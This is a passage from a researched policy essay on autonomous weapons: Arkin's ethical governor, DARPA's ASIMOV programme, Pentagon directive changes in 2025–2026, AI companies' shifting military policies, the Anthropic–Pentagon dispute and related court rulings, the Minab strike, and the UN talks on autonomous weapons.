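One of Arkin's test cases came from Afghanistan in 2006, when American forces watched a large group of Taliban fighters at a funeral and held fire because of rules about cemeteries. In the simulation, the target was valid and an attack was obligatory, but the governor blocked it because of the cemetery prohibition.

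A second program, the "ethical adaptor", runs after the attack. If the damage is worse than the governor predicted, the adaptor adds to a running total that Arkin called "guilt". Each time the total passes a set level, the robot loses the use of more of its weapons. The total cannot fall during the mission.

Arkin expected the robot to be imperfect but argued that it could behave better than soldiers, because it would have no fear or anger and no need to shoot first to protect itself. He cited a 2006 Army survey in which fewer than half of the soldiers and marines serving in Iraq agreed that civilians should be treated with dignity and respect.

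However, the governor depends on correctly identifying fighters, a problem nobody had solved. Suppose ten of the 1,000 people in a market are fighters, and the recognition software correctly classifies 95 percent of fighters and 95 percent of civilians. On average, it will label 9.5 fighters and 49.5 civilians as fighters, so about 84 percent of the people it labels as fighters will be civilians. Even if the governor followed its rules perfectly, it would treat those civilians as fighters. Noel Sharkey, who had attacked the military exemption in the British robot principles, made this inability to tell civilians from fighters one of his main objections to such weapons.

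Arkin also let an operator override the governor's refusal, as long as the operator accepted responsibility. This would leave a record of who ordered the attack, but the override means the governor is not a fundamental safeguard. The governor ran in simulation, and no armed force is known to have fielded it.

#### ASIMOV

In 2024 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for long-range research, started a programme called Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV). It pays seven research teams to develop ways to measure whether an autonomous system is ready for an ethically difficult mission. The programme does not put laws into robots, and DARPA said it would not build weapons or the software that controls them.

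The teams create scenarios in a simulator and vary details that make a decision harder, such as how many bystanders are near a target or how old the intelligence is. They then score how difficult each scenario is and how well a system follows its commander's intent and the Pentagon's ethical principles. DARPA compared its intended result to the scale engineers use to rate a technology's maturity.

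An ASIMOV score could give the senior review a firmer standard than the word "appropriate". But a benchmark protects people only if someone refuses to field weapons that fail it, and no public rule requires a good ASIMOV score for approval.

Singer had written that harming people is the whole point of putting a missile on a drone. Arkin's design allows the weapon to harm people but is meant to restrict whom it may harm. The military paid for both projects, so its funders must have some interest in ethical limits. But funding research on a limit is a much smaller commitment than accepting one on a weapon, and there is no public example of the Pentagon accepting either project's limits on a weapon.

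### Changes in 2025 and 2026

Since 2025 the Pentagon has cut staff who test weapons and study civilian harm, while pushing to field autonomous weapons faster. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to shrink from 94 government employees to 46, arguing that much of its work was redundant. Under Directive 3000.09, this office sets standards for realistic tests of autonomous weapons and judges whether major weapons have met those standards. The Pentagon's next budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

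After newspaper investigations of civilian deaths in American air strikes, the Pentagon adopted a plan in 2022 to learn from such cases, and it opened a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence the following year. In 2025 it moved to dismantle much of this work. Congress had required the centre by law, so cutting its staff was easier than closing it. Hegseth also dismissed the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force in February 2025. The directive still requires legal reviews, but these depend on lawyers feeling free to object.

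On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) set a 90-day deadline of 3 September and requires the Pentagon to review the directive every year. No new text has been widely reported.

Under the memorandum, AI that the military adopts must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and must comply with the law, including the law of war. Contracts or other means must ensure that no company can, without the government's knowledge and approval, disable, degrade or materially modify a system that troops depend on. The introduction mentions precise operations that reduce harm to civilians as a benefit of AI, but the detailed rights protections are for American citizens.

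Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator and Marine veteran, wrote to Hegseth a week later about the risks of revising the directive so quickly. According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), he asked whether the Pentagon's new autonomous warfare group had any staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm. He also warned that an accident could lead a host country to withdraw permission for American bases or flights, and that an enemy might trigger one to bring this about. He probably made this argument because it would give the military a reason of its own to prevent some of the harm to others.

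#### The Senate's draft

By contrast, the defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished drafting on 10 June would put much of the directive into law and spell out parts of it, according to the Arms Control Association. Operators would need to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene or stop it, and take manual control if it failed. The weapon would have to record how it selected its targets, and the Pentagon would log failures and near misses. The draft would also forbid using AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon.

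The same draft urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology and would rely on the shrunken testing office to check the weapons. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) called the measure the committee's first attempt to regulate this area. Most of the text came from Democrats, but the Republican majority accepted it. Two days earlier, Senator Adam Schiff had proposed his own design and safety rules in the U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026).

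#### Control and civilian protection

The table sorts the main safeguards by whom they protect.

| Safeguard | Does it help the operator keep control? | Does it protect civilians? | Direction since 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection against hacking and tampering | Yes | Indirectly | Still required |
| Ban on suppliers disabling or altering AI | Yes | No | Added in June 2026 |
| Limits on the time and area of an attack | Yes | Yes, if the commander chooses them well | Under review with the directive |
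| Realistic testing | Yes | Only if the tests measure harm to civilians | Fewer staff |
| Civilian-harm specialists | Hardly | Yes | Far fewer staff |

The safeguard that mainly serves the operator has become stronger, while the one that mainly serves civilians has weakened. One would expect this if the military responds to the consequences it bears itself. The change could also reflect the current administration's views, since the previous administration built up the civilian-harm staff under the same incentives.

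### How AI companies dropped their bans

Many AI companies once refused military work altogether. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all reversed such bans between 2024 and 2026. xAI and Mistral were also seeking defence partnerships.

| Company | Earlier rule | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No "military and warfare" uses | Removed the phrase in January 2024 but still barred using its models to develop weapons |
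| Anthropic | No exceptions for military or intelligence customers | Allowed exceptions for selected government agencies from June 2024 |
| Meta | No military use of its downloadable Llama models | Opened them to American national security agencies and contractors in November 2024 |
| Google | No AI for weapons, under a pledge from 2018 | Dropped the pledge in February 2025 |

Google had made its pledge after thousands of employees protested against its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. When it dropped the pledge, it cited global competition over AI and argued that democracies should lead. Companies gave much the same reason for weakening their pause commitments. MeriTalk reported that by the summer of 2025 the Pentagon had awarded AI contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

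These bans were all use restrictions, which made them easy to drop. The Institute added military use to its Index in 2026 as one of nine indicators of current harm. Its reviewers criticised even Anthropic, the company with the highest grade, for "questionable military engagements" and recommended stronger safeguards. They also noted American allegations that Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai have ties to China's military, which both companies deny.

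### Anthropic and the Pentagon

When Anthropic began working with the military, it continued to bar customers from using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove both limits from its contract.

In late February Hegseth gave Anthropic a deadline. If it refused, the Pentagon might label it a supply-chain risk or use emergency powers to force it to cooperate. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused on 26 February. The next day Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude, and Hegseth announced that Anthropic would be labeled a supply-chain risk, a term Americans had associated with foreign suppliers that an enemy might use for sabotage. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours.

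#### The reasons on each side

Amodei argued that current AI was not reliable enough for weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement, and that using it this way would endanger troops and civilians. He did not object to such weapons on principle, and offered to help with research to make them more reliable. He also argued that surveillance law had not kept up with AI, which can assemble scattered, lawfully purchased data into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He thought the two threats contradicted each other, because one implied that Claude was dangerous and the other that it was essential.

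Pentagon officials replied that they had no interest in illegal surveillance or in weapons without human involvement, but they objected to a private company deciding which lawful operations the military could carry out. Unlike a supplier, an elected government answers to voters and courts. Officers also cannot plan a mission around software if they may have to argue with its maker over what the contract allows.

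The Pentagon's argument about authority is serious, and it would apply to a supplier with much worse judgment than Anthropic. But it does not explain the designation, because a buyer that dislikes a supplier's terms can buy from another, and the Pentagon had three other companies under contract.

The dispute reverses the roles that Sawyer gave business and the military. A company insisted on safeguards and gave up a large customer to keep them, while the military insisted on removing them. The military may have objected to a company controlling the limits, without wanting to do what they forbade. It had accepted coded locks on nuclear weapons, but the government holds those codes.

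#### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in March, challenging the government's two designations, issued under different laws, in separate courts. In August a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

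The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic had told the courts that it could not switch off or alter Claude once the model was running on the military's classified systems.

If other courts follow the appeals ruling, it could discourage built-in safeguards more than contractual ones. A company has to shape a model's behavior to build in a limit, and has to update the model to repair that limit. The majority treated both powers as a risk. The June memorandum allows changes that the government knows about and approves, so a company could still build in a limit that the military wants.

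#### Contract limits and built-in limits

Anthropic's two limits were contractual, and either would have been hard to build fully into Claude. For example, an analyst might ask a model to rank 50 vehicles by military value. The request looks the same whether an officer will check every vehicle on the list or a computer will send the list straight to a drone. Refusal training therefore could not reliably enforce a requirement for human review in a model that sees only the request.

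An effective built-in limit would have to be outside the model. For example, the weapon could require a signal from a person before each attack, sent through a circuit that the model cannot operate. Some nuclear weapons similarly need a human signal to arm. But the weapon's manufacturer and the military would have to install the circuit, because a company that supplies only the model has no access to the trigger.

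OpenAI's agreement combines both approaches. According to the company's published account, the contract allows all lawful uses and bars OpenAI's models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. That clause may prohibit very little, because Directive 3000.09 requires human judgment rather than human control. OpenAI also limited the military to models running in the cloud, with the company's own safety filters. The cloud restriction is closer to a built-in limit, because a drone that has lost its connection cannot use a model in a distant data centre, though a connected drone could.

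### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the day after Hegseth announced the designation, a strike hit a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran, reportedly killing around 120 children. The New York Times reported in March that a preliminary American inquiry had found the United States responsible. The school had once been part of the Iranian naval base beside it, and officers had set the target using outdated intelligence.

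The military used AI extensively to find and prioritise targets in the Iran campaign, and press reports linked Claude to this strike. Public evidence does not establish that Claude or any other AI system selected the school, or that an officer relied on AI output when approving the strike. When reporters pressed Amodei, he conceded that he did not know how the military had used Claude. According to the Future of Life Institute, he maintained that the use "doesn't even violate our red lines" because a human had made the final decision.

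If Amodei was right, a strike that killed many children at a school could comply with the strictest limits any leading AI company had tried to impose on the Pentagon. Anthropic's limit on weapons requires a human to take part in the decision, but it doesn't require that person to have current information or enough time to check it. An old map misleads an officer as much as a computer, and software that proposes targets faster leaves people less time to notice that a target has become a school.

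Directive 3000.09 would probably not have helped either. It covers weapon systems, and a program that only recommends targets for people to approve may not count as part of one. Gallego asked the Pentagon in a letter what protections it planned for such recommendations. The Pentagon had also cut staff, including specialists in civilian harm, who keep lists of schools and hospitals up to date, but nobody has shown that a larger staff would have caught this error.

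Secrecy makes all of this hard to settle. The public does not know which AI outputs officers saw before the strike, how long they spent checking them, or whether they ever rejected a recommendation. The records of any senior reviews and waivers go to congressional committees, and part of the June memorandum is a classified annex. The military also keeps information from Anthropic, which makes the model. The company may not know how the military uses it, in which case an auditor with full access to Anthropic could not find out either.

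### A new command and new international talks

The Pentagon is meanwhile reorganising to buy and use far more of these weapons. Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in a speech on 30 September 2026 (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). It would be the military's twelfth combatant command and bring scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters.

*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports on a one-page memo of 30 November that Vincent obtained. The Pentagon plans to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and wants the command to begin operating by 1 October. The memo describes the command's mission as rapidly building cheap unmanned systems at scale and "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying expensive enemy weapons with cheap ones. The passages that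 Vincent quotes do not mention testing or civilians, though a one-page memo about deadlines might well leave them out.

A new combatant command needs authorisation from Congress. The Senate Armed Services Committee supported a similar command in the same bill as its rules on human supervision, so lawmakers could make those rules a condition of authorisation. But according to the memo, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not legislate.

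Cheap weapons in large numbers also leave an operator less time to supervise each one. An operator responsible for 100 drones, each of which needs a decision every ten minutes, has six seconds per decision, compared with one minute for the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado.

Other governments face the same pressure, which is the main argument for agreeing on limits together. Countries have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under a United Nations treaty on conventional weapons. About 30 of them and 165 nongovernmental organisations want a ban, according to the Congressional Research Service. The United States does not want one, and has argued that automated targeting can be more accurate and so spare civilians. This is possible, but it depends on the military using the accuracy to protect them.

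On 21 November 2026 governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to draft a text, and that governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed taking five years to reach a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. The forum works by consensus, so either country can block a text. The new American command is due to begin operating more than a year before the experts' deadline.
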